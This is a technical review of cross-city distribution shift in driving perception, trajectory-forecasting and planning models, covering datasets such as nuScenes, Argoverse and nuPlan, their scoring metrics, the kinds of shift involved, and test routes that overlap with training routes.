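# Cross-City Distribution Shift in Driving Perception and Trajectory Prediction Models

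## Driving models, city datasets and the scores used to compare them

Automated vehicles use learned models to detect road users, label the parts of a street, predict how traffic will move and, increasingly, plan the vehicle's own path. Engineers train these models on recordings from particular cities. Using a model elsewhere leads to distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers who study cross-city transfer measure how this shift affects accuracy, which usually falls, and look for ways to recover the lost accuracy.

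In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only drives from Boston to train SparseDrive, a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path for the car. They then ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The planned positions were on average 0.61 m from where the human driver went on the Boston recordings, and between 1.06 and 1.32 m away in Singapore, depending on the district. More of the planned paths in Singapore would also have ended in a collision.

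Here Boston is the source city, whose labelled data trained the model, and Singapore is the target city. A source-only model is one used in the target city without further training. Its larger error in Singapore does not by itself show how much the change of city hurt performance, because Singapore's streets may be harder for any model, including one trained there. A fairer reference is a target-trained model, which is trained on labelled data from the target city. The transfer gap is the difference in performance between the target-trained and source-only models on the same target test data. If the first scores 70 and the second 50, the gap is 20 points, and a method that raises the source-only model to 60 closes half of it. Fang and colleagues used the Boston score as their reference instead, so their figures mix the effect of changing cities with the difficulty of the target city.

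### What each model takes in and puts out

A 3D detector takes in a lidar scan, camera images or both. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The detector outputs an upright box for each road user it finds, with a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian" and a confidence value. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes each box with seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading.

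A semantic segmenter assigns a class, such as road, building, sky or person, to every pixel in a single image. It does not output boxes or distances. The best-known benchmark for this task is Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defined 30 classes and kept the 19 that were common enough to score.

Many driving systems also carry an HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, boundaries and crossings. An online mapper estimates the same features from sensor data as the car drives. Its output is either a grid of labelled cells or a set of lines with coordinates. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) distinguishes online mapping from finding the car's position in a stored map, and only online mapping is useful in a city that has not been mapped.

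Motion forecasters normally take in the recent positions, speeds and headings of nearby road users, usually with a map, rather than sensor data. They output several possible future paths for a road user, each with a probability. The time spans vary by dataset. In *UniTraj*, a software framework that brings several forecasting datasets into one format, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) list 5 seconds of past and 6 of future for Argoverse 2, but 1 second of past and 8 of future for Waymo's motion data. Errors in metres on the two datasets can therefore be compared only after both are cut to the same length.

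An end-to-end planner is a single network that takes in camera images, sometimes lidar, the car's own speed and acceleration, and a coarse instruction such as "left", and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Other planners start from tracked objects and a map, as most do in nuPlan, the planning benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*. Unfamiliar traffic rules can disrupt these planners, but unfamiliar house fronts cannot, because the planners don't take in images.

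### The city datasets

Nearly all published work on the subject uses a small group of public datasets, and their contents limit which comparisons are possible. The oldest in common use is KITTI. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* that it covers only one mid-sized German city and the surrounding countryside, by day and in clear weather.

Datasets from different cities usually also differ in their sensors and labelling rules, so a drop in a model's score between them can't be attributed to the city alone. Comparing cities within one dataset is cleaner. For nuScenes, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two small electric cars with identical sensor layouts in Boston and Singapore. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) recorded the first Argoverse with a single fleet design in Pittsburgh and Miami, which allows the same kind of comparison.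 Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) covered six cities in its successor, *Argoverse 2*, and they justify including more cities by noting that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

The number of hours in a driving dataset is a poor measure of its variety. Lyft's prediction dataset (Houston, Chen and colleagues, *One Thousand and One Hours*, 2020) contains 1,118 hours of driving, all on one 6.8-mile route. According to *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), 20 vehicles drove that route in Palo Alto over four months. Lyft also released a separate, much smaller dataset for object detection, and papers call both of them "Lyft". Argoverse 2 has only 763 hours of forecasting data but covers 2,220 km of distinct roadway. *NAVSIM* (2024) created its dataset by filtering the easy moments out of nuPlan rather than recording new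 drives.

| Dataset | Cities | Sensors | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | Stereo camera, 1 lidar | 14,999 pairs of image and lidar scan | Wang and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | 50, mostly German | Stereo camera | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | Cordts and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | Caesar and colleagues |
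| Argoverse 1 | Miami, Pittsburgh | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 113 labelled segments of 15–30 s; 324,557 forecasting sequences of 5 s | Chang and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 1,000 labelled sequences; 20,000 unlabelled lidar sequences; 250,000 forecasting scenarios of 11 s | Wilson and colleagues |
| Waymo Open (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 1,150 scenes of 20 s | Sun and colleagues |
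| Waymo Open (motion) | 6 | Object tracks and map | 574 hours | Wilson and colleagues |
| Lyft (detection) | Palo Alto | 7 cameras, 3 lidars | 18,634 front-view images with lidar | Wang and colleagues |
| Lyft (prediction) | Palo Alto, one route | Object tracks and map | 170,000 scenes of 25 s | Houston and colleagues |
| nuPlan | Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Object tracks and map; cameras and lidar for 128 hours | 1,282 hours | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
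| NAVSIM | Drawn from nuPlan | 8 cameras, 5 lidars merged into one point cloud | 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples | *NAVSIM* |

In Cityscapes, each city appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the standard test already uses new cities, though mostly German ones. In several of the other datasets, the standard test sets include streets that also appear in the training sets.

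### Scores for boxes and pixels

Most detection scores rest on intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a predicted box fits a real one:

IoU = volume the two boxes share ÷ volume they cover together

If a detector returns a box for a 4 m long car with the right size and heading but 0.8 m too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3.2 m of length and together cover 4.8 m. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 3.2 ÷ 4.8, or 0.67. Wang and colleagues follow KITTI in counting a car as detected only when the IoU exceeds 0.7, so they would count this detection as an error.

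Average precision (AP) combines hits and errors over all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of returned boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. A lower threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and tends to lower precision. AP is the area under the curve that results:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

where p(r) is the best precision available at recall r or higher. Take a street with three cars and a detector that returns four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong, right and wrong. It finds one car at a precision of 1, another at a precision of 2/3, and the last never. AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.56, which papers usually print as 56. The mean over several classes is mAP. Some papers add a bird's-eye-view AP, which compares only the outlines on the ground and so forgives a wrong height.

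To compute AP on nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues match a box to an object by the distance between their centres on the ground, not by IoU, and average the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced box above fails the 0.5 m limit and passes the other three. They wanted to separate detection from size and orientation, and they observed that a small shift leaves a pedestrian's narrow box with no overlap. The choice matters for cross-city work because a detector that puts every car in the right place but makes every car too short can keep a high AP on nuScenes and lose much of it under KITTI's rule.

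For segmentation, Cordts and colleagues count pixels over the whole test set, class by class:

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN is the number that belong to the class but were not assigned to it. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU. Suppose an image has 95 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and a segmenter mislabels five of each as the other. The IoU is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 for road and 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 for the pedestrian, so the mIoU is 0.62, even though more than 90% of the pixels are correct. Because mIoU gives rare and common classes equal weight, a few unfamiliar kinds of object in a new city can make it drop sharply.

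### Scores for forecasts

A forecaster returns several paths, usually six in current benchmarks, and the standard scores use only the best one. For each predicted path, d₁, d₂, …, d_T are the distances from the path the road user took, from the first time step to the last.

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) ÷ T

FDE = d_T

These are the average and the final displacement error. The lowest value that any of the predicted paths reaches is minADE or minFDE.

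If path A is off by 0.5, 1 and 3 m at three time steps and path B is off by 2 m at each, path A has an ADE of 1.5 m and an FDE of 3 m, and path B has 2 m for both. So minADE is 1.5 m, from A, and minFDE is 2 m, from B. Under the original Argoverse rule, minADE would also be 2 m, because Chang and colleagues pick the path with the best endpoint and report that path's average error. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best endpoint is more than 2 m off.

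Neither minADE nor minFDE takes account of probability, and brier-minFDE is an attempt to mend this:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gave to the best path. If path B had a probability of 0.3, the score is 2 + 0.49 = 2.49. With 0.9 it would be 2.01. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a model that all but ruled out what really happened pays at most the equivalent of one metre. Chang and colleagues name a further weakness of scores that take the minimum: a model with five good paths does no better than a model with one good path and four bad ones. A planner has to act on the whole set, and for it the two are hardly the same.

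### Scores for planners, in open and closed loop

Open-loop testing compares the path a planner proposes at each moment with a recording of a human driving. The planner's proposals don't affect where the car goes. Planning L2 error is the straight-line distance between the planned and recorded positions, commonly averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead, so distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 m give an error of 0.7 m. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that run into another road user's recorded position.

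Both scores are easy to compute but can be misleading. *NAVSIM* argues that L2 error penalizes a safe path for differing from the human driver's, and that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving. A network that ignored the cameras and extrapolated from the car's own motion has matched the best published L2 errors on nuScenes. The dataset also has no official planning score, so research groups wrote their own versions, which can give substantially different results. In the paper by Fang and colleagues, SparseDrive's L2 error on clean nuScenes data is 1.13 m in a table that scores endpoints on frames with a complete three-second future, and about 0.6 m elsewhere in the paper. This difference is as large as many of the cross-city effects that researchers want to measure.

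In closed-loop testing, the planner's actions change what happens next. The nuPlan simulator carries out the plan, moves the car and returns the new situation to the planner, so small errors can build up. Surrounding vehicles can replay their recorded movements, but a replayed car may then hit the back of a test car that brakes earlier than the human driver did. Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore also provide vehicles that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording in both cases. Planners that use camera input also need images from positions the recording car never visited. Simulators such as CARLA generate images with computer graphics, but these differ from real images, which adds a second distribution shift to the one between cities.

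NAVSIM, a benchmark as well as a dataset, lies between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits itself to a path. A simulated car follows the path for four seconds while all other traffic replays the recording. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it has one with a static object and 0 if it has one with a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. EP measures progress from 0 to 1, relative to what the rule-based planner could safely have achieved. TTC is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a set minimum, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits. A safe, comfortable drive with progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.92. The score would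 be 0.50 if the car got too close to another car, and 0 if it left the drivable area.

The evaluator computes PDMS for each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting dataset averages into the formula instead. Suppose one scene is perfect and scores 1, while another has both a collision and a departure from the road and scores 0. The true mean is 0.5, but applying the formula to the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

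On the benchmark's test set, holding speed and direction constant scores 20.6 out of 100, and the human drivers score 94.8. By January 2026, *Driving on Registers* (2026) had reported 94.6 for a camera-only planner trained with extra simulated data, so the best planners have little room left to improve on this test. NAVSIM's second version is harder because it adds starting positions in which the car is shifted or rotated. Its extended score, given in full in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), also adds driving direction and traffic-light compliance as multipliers and lane keeping as a weighted term. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. *NAVSIM* compared about 150 planners and found that PDMS tracked closed-loop results more closely than displacement errors did, but a four-second test with one decision cannot measure errors that accumulate over successive decisions.

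### What the new city supplies

Remedies for the transfer gap differ most in what they need from the target city, and a fair comparison has to hold that constant.

Domain generalization means training a model to work in a city without using any data from that city. The usual test leaves one city out of training. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) does this with a planner on nuPlan, training on Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas and testing on Singapore, the only one of the four where traffic keeps left. A new city is harder than new streets in a known one, and *Localization Is All You Evaluate* recommends testing each separately.

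A company can often record driving data in a new city long before anyone labels it. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses these unlabelled recordings to adjust a model trained on labelled source data. Some methods train the network to produce similar internal features for both cities. Others use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as human labels. Wang and colleagues' method needs only the average size of cars in the target area, which registration or sales figures can supply, so it falls between unsupervised domain adaptation and the setting with no target data.

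Few-shot fine-tuning continues training a source model on a small number of labelled examples from the target city. The labelling time depends on the task. For segmentation, Cordts and colleagues report more than an hour and a half of work per finely labelled image, so even 100 images take some 150 hours. Forecasting labels take far less work because they are simply what the road user did next, which the recording contains a few seconds later. With a reliable tracker, unlabelled recordings can therefore supply their own labels, so a method that needs no labels offers less of an advantage in forecasting than in segmentation.

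Test-time adaptation updates the model while the car is driving, using unlabelled data as it arrives. The model cannot use later frames and has little time for each update. Fang and colleagues distinguish methods that work on any trained model from those that require an extra training task beforehand. They also separate methods that start afresh from those that carry their changes forward. Carrying changes forward gives the model longer to adjust to a city, but its mistakes can accumulate. In their nuScenes tests, Fang and colleagues reset the network at the end of every scene, after about 20 seconds of driving.

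## How cities differ and which kinds of distribution shift result

A model trained in Boston can fail in Singapore because the streets look unfamiliar, because the mix of road users is different, or because the same situation requires a different response. Unlabelled recordings from the new city help with only some of these problems, so the choice of remedy depends on the cause.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

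Let x be what a model takes in and y the correct answer. The data from one city follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, but the correct answer for a given input, p(y | x), does not. Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Under conditional shift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input is different in the new city.

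The kind of shift depends on the model's input as well as on the two cities. Unfamiliar shop signs are a covariate shift for a segmenter, because the images change but a pixel on a Chinese or Tamil sign still belongs to the class "building". A network that had learned the correct rule for all images would lose no accuracy, but one trained only on Boston has learned a rule that works on Boston images and may label a bright hanging sign as a traffic sign. The same signs cause no shift for a forecaster that takes in only tracks and a map.

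If a target city has many more motor scooters than the source city, the best label for unclear objects changes, even when scooters look the same in both cities (label shift). Suppose that 60% of scooters and 20% of bicycles appear as the same blurred outline in the distance. In the source city, one two-wheeler in ten is a scooter, so the outline is a scooter with probability 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25. In the target city, three in four are scooters, so the probability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90, and a detector that still labels the outline a bicycle is usually wrong. If scooters look the same in both cities, this can be corrected by multiplying the odds by the change in the class ratio, here a factor of 27 (from 1:9 to 3:1). The correction is not enough if the scooters' appearance also changes, for example because those in the target city carry large delivery boxes.

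Driving on the left is harder to classify because the type of shift depends on whether the model can tell the side of travel from its input. A planner might receive a camera image and an instruction to turn right, which means staying close to the near kerb in Boston but crossing the opposing lane in Singapore. If the image shows oncoming traffic or lane arrows, the side of travel is clear, so a single network could learn both kinds of turn and the shift is a covariate shift. On an empty road without markings, the same image could come from either city but needs a different path in each, which makes it a conditional shift. Similarly, a forecaster can get the side of travel from a map that stores lane directions, but not from one car's straight track towards a junction. Adding the side of travel as an input would turn the conditional shift into a covariate shift, although a model trained only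 in Boston would still have no experience of driving on the left.

Unlabelled data from a new city provide information only about the input distribution, p(x). They can show new shop signs and, with some assumptions, new class frequencies, but not whether the same input now has a different correct answer. Forecasting is a partial exception because the later part of each recording serves as the label for the earlier part.

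### What differs from one city to the next

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists road geometry, traffic density, driving norms and regulation as factors that may differ when a forecasting model is used in a new place. Differences in vehicles, street appearance and weather also affect models that use cameras or lidar.

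Road layout differs even within one country. Las Vegas has intersections with eight parallel lanes in each direction, which a planner trained in Boston is unlikely to have seen. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counted types of driving situation in about 120 hours of nuPlan data from Boston and the same amount from Singapore. Types that combined several elements occurred on average more than 2,000 times each in Singapore and fewer than 1,000 times each in Boston, but Boston had more cases of a vehicle driving ahead and more approaches to a crossing. These counts depend on the routes as much as on the cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that nuPlan's drivers followed known routes between set starting points and goals, such as the hotels and casinos on the Las Vegas Strip.

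Traffic rules can differ in law or only in custom. Singapore requires driving on the left by law. *LiOn-XA* (2024), which adapts lidar segmentation from the American to the Singaporean half of nuScenes, treats this as a change in scene layout. That is reasonable for segmentation, because points on a car have the same label on either side of the road. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, a custom that no map records. A forecasting model trained in another city would predict that the turning car will wait. Unless some earlier movement shows what the driver will do, this is a conditional shift.

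Vehicle fleets differ by location in how common each class is and in the shapes of the vehicles. Miami has more mopeds than Detroit, which mostly affects class frequency. Average car length varies between countries, and lidar detectors are sensitive to this difference in shape.

Differences in street appearance are the hardest to list because nobody knows in advance what to count. Caesar and colleagues name vegetation, buildings and road markings as differences between Boston and Singapore. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues look for such differences automatically in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026). They crop each road user with some of its surroundings, divide the crops into two sets, for instance by city, and use a vision-language model to find a description that fits one set better than the other. They pay particular attention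 to sparse differences, which apply to only a small share of the objects even in the set where they occur. For example, if one in fifty pedestrians in the new city carries a parasol and none did in the old one, the average image hardly changes, but a detector may miss those pedestrians.

The weather and time of day in a driving dataset depend only partly on the city. Singapore has no winter, but whether a dataset contains rain or darkness also depends on when the cars were driving.

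Density and local habits affect forecasters and planners most. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston and crowded pick-up points at Las Vegas casinos. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in good driving between cities comes from habit and how much from the roads. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that the map determines much of it. Their Boston-trained driving policy reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios, and practice in a simulator on Singapore's map raised this to over 90% without any recordings of local drivers. But success in this test means reaching a goal position in time, which depends heavily on road geometry, so the result is weaker evidence about customs such as who yields to whom.

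### Driving behaviour in the four nuPlan cities

*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri et al., 2024) gives the most direct measurements of local driving. It first compares the distance between the recording car and the car ahead in Pittsburgh, Boston, Las Vegas and Singapore. The distributions differed clearly, and the average gap was shorter in Boston than in Pittsburgh. However, the gaps were chosen by the recording cars' drivers, whom the company had instructed to drive naturally and safely, so they reflect the company's staff as well as local traffic.

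The other measurement concerns the surrounding vehicles. Vasudevan and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a car follows the one in front, to each city's recordings. The formula has five parameters θ: a target speed, a minimum gap, a headway time (the extra gap in seconds of travel), and limits on acceleration and braking. For each city they searched a grid of values for the set that brought the simulated positions closest to the recorded ones:

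θ(city) = the θ that minimizes ‖X_simulated(θ) − X_recorded‖²

The fitted target speed was 10 m/s everywhere. The table lists the other fitted values. Its last column shows the following gap they imply when both cars travel at 5 m/s, calculated as the minimum gap plus speed times headway time.

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway time (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) | Implied gap at 5 m/s (m) |
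|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston and Las Vegas tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The minimum gaps are consistent with this, but they dominate following distance only when traffic is almost at a standstill. Above 1 m/s, Boston's longer headway time outweighs its smaller minimum gap, and at 5 m/s the fitted Boston driver leaves nearly twice as much room as the fitted Pittsburgh driver. The recorded gaps therefore support the ranking for moving traffic, but the fit does not. The parameters may also reflect more than temperament. A braking limit of 0.5 m/s² in Las Vegas could come from long, wide roads as easily as from gentle drivers.

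Cities were a rather coarse way to divide driving behaviour in work by Vasudevan and colleagues, who fitted each recording separately and grouped the results. A planner that used the groups to simulate other vehicles worked best with 16 groups, four times the number of cities. On nuPlan's harder test set, in closed loop with reacting traffic, it scored 78.87 out of 100, against 78.02 for a version with one behaviour per city. Many of the groups contained recordings from several cities. Leaving a city out when training the part that predicts behaviour lowered the planner's score on this test by at most 0.4 points. The small drop is encouraging, but most of this planner consists of fixed rules that don't depend on training data, which limits how much a new city could affect it.

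### Separating the city from the equipment and the hour

Tests across datasets change the sensors as well as the location. The 32-beam lidar on the nuScenes cars and Waymo's five lidars produce different point clouds of the same parked car. Labelling rules also differ. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuScenes team discarded boxes without lidar or radar points but kept boxes for objects that the cameras couldn't see. A camera-only detector scores lower for missing those objects in any city. The nuScenes maps include traffic lights, stop lines and walkways, whereas the Argoverse 2 maps focus on lane geometry, paint markings and crossings. A forecaster that relies on stop lines therefore loses that input when it moves from nuScenes to Argoverse 2, even if the streets are similar.

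Coordinate conventions can cause large errors that have nothing to do with either city. KITTI gives a box's position as the centre of its bottom face, while nuScenes gives the centre of the whole box. If a conversion script doesn't account for this, every predicted box for a 1.5 m tall car ends up 0.75 m too high or too low. An otherwise perfect box then overlaps the true box by only half its height, and the IoU is 0.75 ÷ 2.25 = 0.33, far below KITTI's threshold of 0.7. The bird's-eye-view score doesn't change, so when a detector scores well in bird's-eye view but poorly in 3D, it is worth checking the coordinates before attributing the errors to the change of city.

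Some researchers test the shifts separately. *Fusion-then-Distillation* (2024) adapts a segmentation model from day to night and from the United States to Singapore within nuScenes. It also adapts from A2D2 to SemanticKITTI to represent a change of sensors; both datasets come from Germany, so the country stays the same.

Even within nuScenes, though, the change from Boston to Singapore is partly a change from day to night. *DualCross* (2023) counts 467 labelled scenes from Boston and 383 from Singapore, and 99 of the total are at night. *PreSight* (2024) divides the dataset by district, and its counts place at least 66 of the night scenes in Singapore. The other 33 come from Boston's Seaport or Singapore's Queenstown district. Night scenes therefore make up 17% to 26% of the Singapore data and at most 7% of the Boston data.

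Singapore's larger share of night scenes may account for much of what looks like a city effect. Caesar and colleagues scored three detectors, trained on both cities, on parts of the validation set. Compared with the full set, the two camera models had 6% and 8% lower mAP on Singapore scenes and 55% and 58% lower mAP at night. The lidar model's mAP was 1% lower on Singapore scenes and 36% lower at night. If mAP simply averaged over scenes, Singapore's extra night scenes alone would lower the camera models' mAP by 3% to 9%, about as much as it fell. The same calculation gives a drop of 2% to 6% for the lidar model, more than it actually had. These estimates are rough because night scenes contain few objects and so count for less. Caesar and colleagues suggest that differences in object appearance and class frequencies caused the Singapore drop.

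The remedy is to compare only daytime scenes across cities. The city-to-city test in *DualCross* includes night scenes because it uses all 850 labelled scenes. The nuPlan dataset avoids the problem because Karnchanachari and colleagues used one vehicle model in all four cities and left out night and heavy rain.

### Two ways to compute a loss

Even when equipment and lighting are held constant, the reported "loss" from changing cities can mean two things. The drop is a single model's score in the source city minus its score in the target city. The transfer gap compares two models in the same city.

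Suppose that city A has wide, quiet streets and city B has narrow, crowded ones. Two detectors of the same design, one trained in each city, get these invented AP scores:

| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 80 | 60 |
| Trained in B | 70 | 65 |

The detector trained in A drops by 20 points when it moves to B. Yet a detector trained in B gets only 65 there, so the transfer gap is 5 points. In the other direction the two measures even have opposite signs. The detector trained in B improves by 5 points when it moves to A, and the drop is −5, although it remains 10 points behind the detector trained there. The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

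drop = transfer gap + (source-trained score in source − target-trained score in target)

The 20-point drop from city A to city B splits into 5 points and 15 points. The 15 points reflect how much harder city B is, and no adaptation method can be expected to recover them.

Some cities are harder for a planner even when it has trained on them. In tests by Vasudevan and colleagues, a planner trained on all four nuPlan cities scored 97.25 in Las Vegas and 92.42 in Pittsburgh. This 4.8-point difference is not a transfer loss, since the training data included both cities. Leaving Pittsburgh out of training lowered the score there by only 0.4 points.

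The transfer gap also has a weakness, because it depends on how good the target-trained model is. *DualCross* uses 350 training scenes from Boston and 287 from Singapore, so a Singapore-trained model has 18% less training data. This probably makes the gap smaller than it would be with equal amounts. A fair comparison would use the same number of training scenes for both models and ideally include all four scores.

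### Estimating the loss before testing

Labelled test data from a new city are expensive, so it would be useful to predict the loss from the recordings alone. The best-known theoretical result on the question is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010):

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a binary classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that it misclassifies. The divergence term ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap, over all pairs of models of the chosen type, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that type can reach.

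To prove the bound, let h* be the model that reaches λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most ½ d. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The terms correspond loosely to the kinds of shift. New shop signs can increase the divergence but leave λ small, because one good model could handle both cities. Conditional shift raises λ. If a fifth of the inputs are ambiguous images of empty roads that need opposite answers in the two cities, any model is wrong about them in one city or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. Methods that make the features of two cities look alike reduce the divergence, but they may do so by removing the cue that showed which side traffic drives on, which increases λ.

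The bound gives no usable number for a detector. It applies to yes-or-no answers and error rates, but a detector returns a set of boxes, and AP is not an average of errors over inputs. The divergence term is also too pessimistic for large networks. If a network can recognize Singapore from its palm trees, some pair of networks disagrees on almost every Singapore image and almost no Boston image. The term is then close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%. Finally, calculating λ requires labels from the target city.

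In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 24 trajectory datasets. The network compresses each road user's movements, and the map where available, into 32 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the past movements and predict future ones. They then used the mean and covariance of these numbers to describe each dataset as a 32-dimensional normal distribution, and compared datasets by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another.

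KL divergence depends on direction, which is useful here because transfer between datasets can too. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean, the divergence is 0.65 when one with a standard deviation of 3 is used to approximate one with a standard deviation of 1. The reverse gives 2.90, because the narrow distribution assigns very little probability to much of the wide one's range. Westny and colleagues found the same pattern between real datasets. The divergence is 358 when Waymo's motion data are used to approximate nuScenes, and 36,602 when nuScenes is used to approximate Waymo's data. Consistent with this, forecasters trained on Waymo's data transfer better to nuScenes than those trained on nuScenes do to Waymo's data.

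To test the measure, they trained a reduced version of the forecaster QCNet on each dataset and ran it unchanged on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and minADE over three seconds was 0.811, where 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order on both. For the ratio of mean speeds in the two datasets, a much simpler measure, the correlation was 0.624.

The figure of 0.811 probably overstates how well the method works. The 24 datasets include pedestrians filmed from above and cars on German motorways, and telling those apart is easier than ranking one city against another. Westny and colleagues also chose the covariance estimation settings partly by the correlation those settings produced on the same pairs. And they correlated divergence with raw error rather than the transfer gap, so a target dataset that is hard for every forecaster can raise the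 correlation for reasons unrelated to transfer.

A further test avoids the last problem by keeping the target fixed and comparing sources. Choosing the source with the lowest divergence picked one of the three best for 83% of the targets, against 38% for the closest mean speed and 21% for the largest dataset. Forecast error with the lowest-divergence source was on average 21% above that of the best available source. This result is useful to a company that has already recorded traffic in a new city and must choose which dataset to train on first. It doesn't extend to choosing between cities, because the comparison pools Boston and Singapore in nuScenes and all six cities in Argoverse 2.

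## Test routes that overlap with training routes

The drop and the transfer gap both depend on the score of a model trained and tested in the same city. In most driving datasets, many test drives follow the same streets as the training drives. A network can then score well partly because it trained on images of the same places, which makes the loss from changing cities look larger than it is.

The easiest test uses new drives on streets in the training data. The traffic and weather may differ, but the buildings and lanes are the same. A harder test uses new streets in a training city. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* calls this near extrapolation and calls testing in a new city far extrapolation. Only far extrapolation measures cross-city distribution shift, and some planning studies make it harder by training in only one city. Both kinds of extrapolation need a geographically disjoint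 split, in which no test location appears in the training data.

Suppose a mapper trained in city B scores 70 on the streets it was trained on and 55 on new streets in B, while a mapper trained in city A scores 45 on both sets of streets. The usual test uses the training streets and gives a transfer gap of 25 points, 15 of which come from the city B mapper's familiarity with those streets. The gap on new streets is 10 points. Familiarity has some practical value, since a company may already have recorded every street where its cars operate, though such a company could also store a map of those streets and would have less need for online mapping.

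### How the same street gets into both sets

Dataset makers usually cut their recordings into short sequences and assign each whole sequence to the training, validation or test set. This keeps nearly identical frames, recorded half a second apart, in the same set, but streets can still appear in more than one set because the recording cars pass the same places on different days. nuScenes covers only about 5 km² and Argoverse 2 about 17 km². According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, 79.4% of nuScenes validation samples and 85.5% of its test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. The shares for Argoverse 2 are 45.0% and 41.9%. The first Argoverse dataset and Cityscapes use separate areas for training and testing.

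An online mapper learns to associate images with the local map. If the same shop front and traffic sign appear in training and test images, the network can use them to recognize the place and output the map it learned there, shifted slightly to fit the car's new position. This is closer to locating the car in a stored map than to working out the road layout from the images. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* gives an example from MapTR, a mapper that uses only the current camera images. When trained on the original nuScenes split, MapTR drew a side road that no image showed and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers, but it drew neither when trained on a disjoint split.

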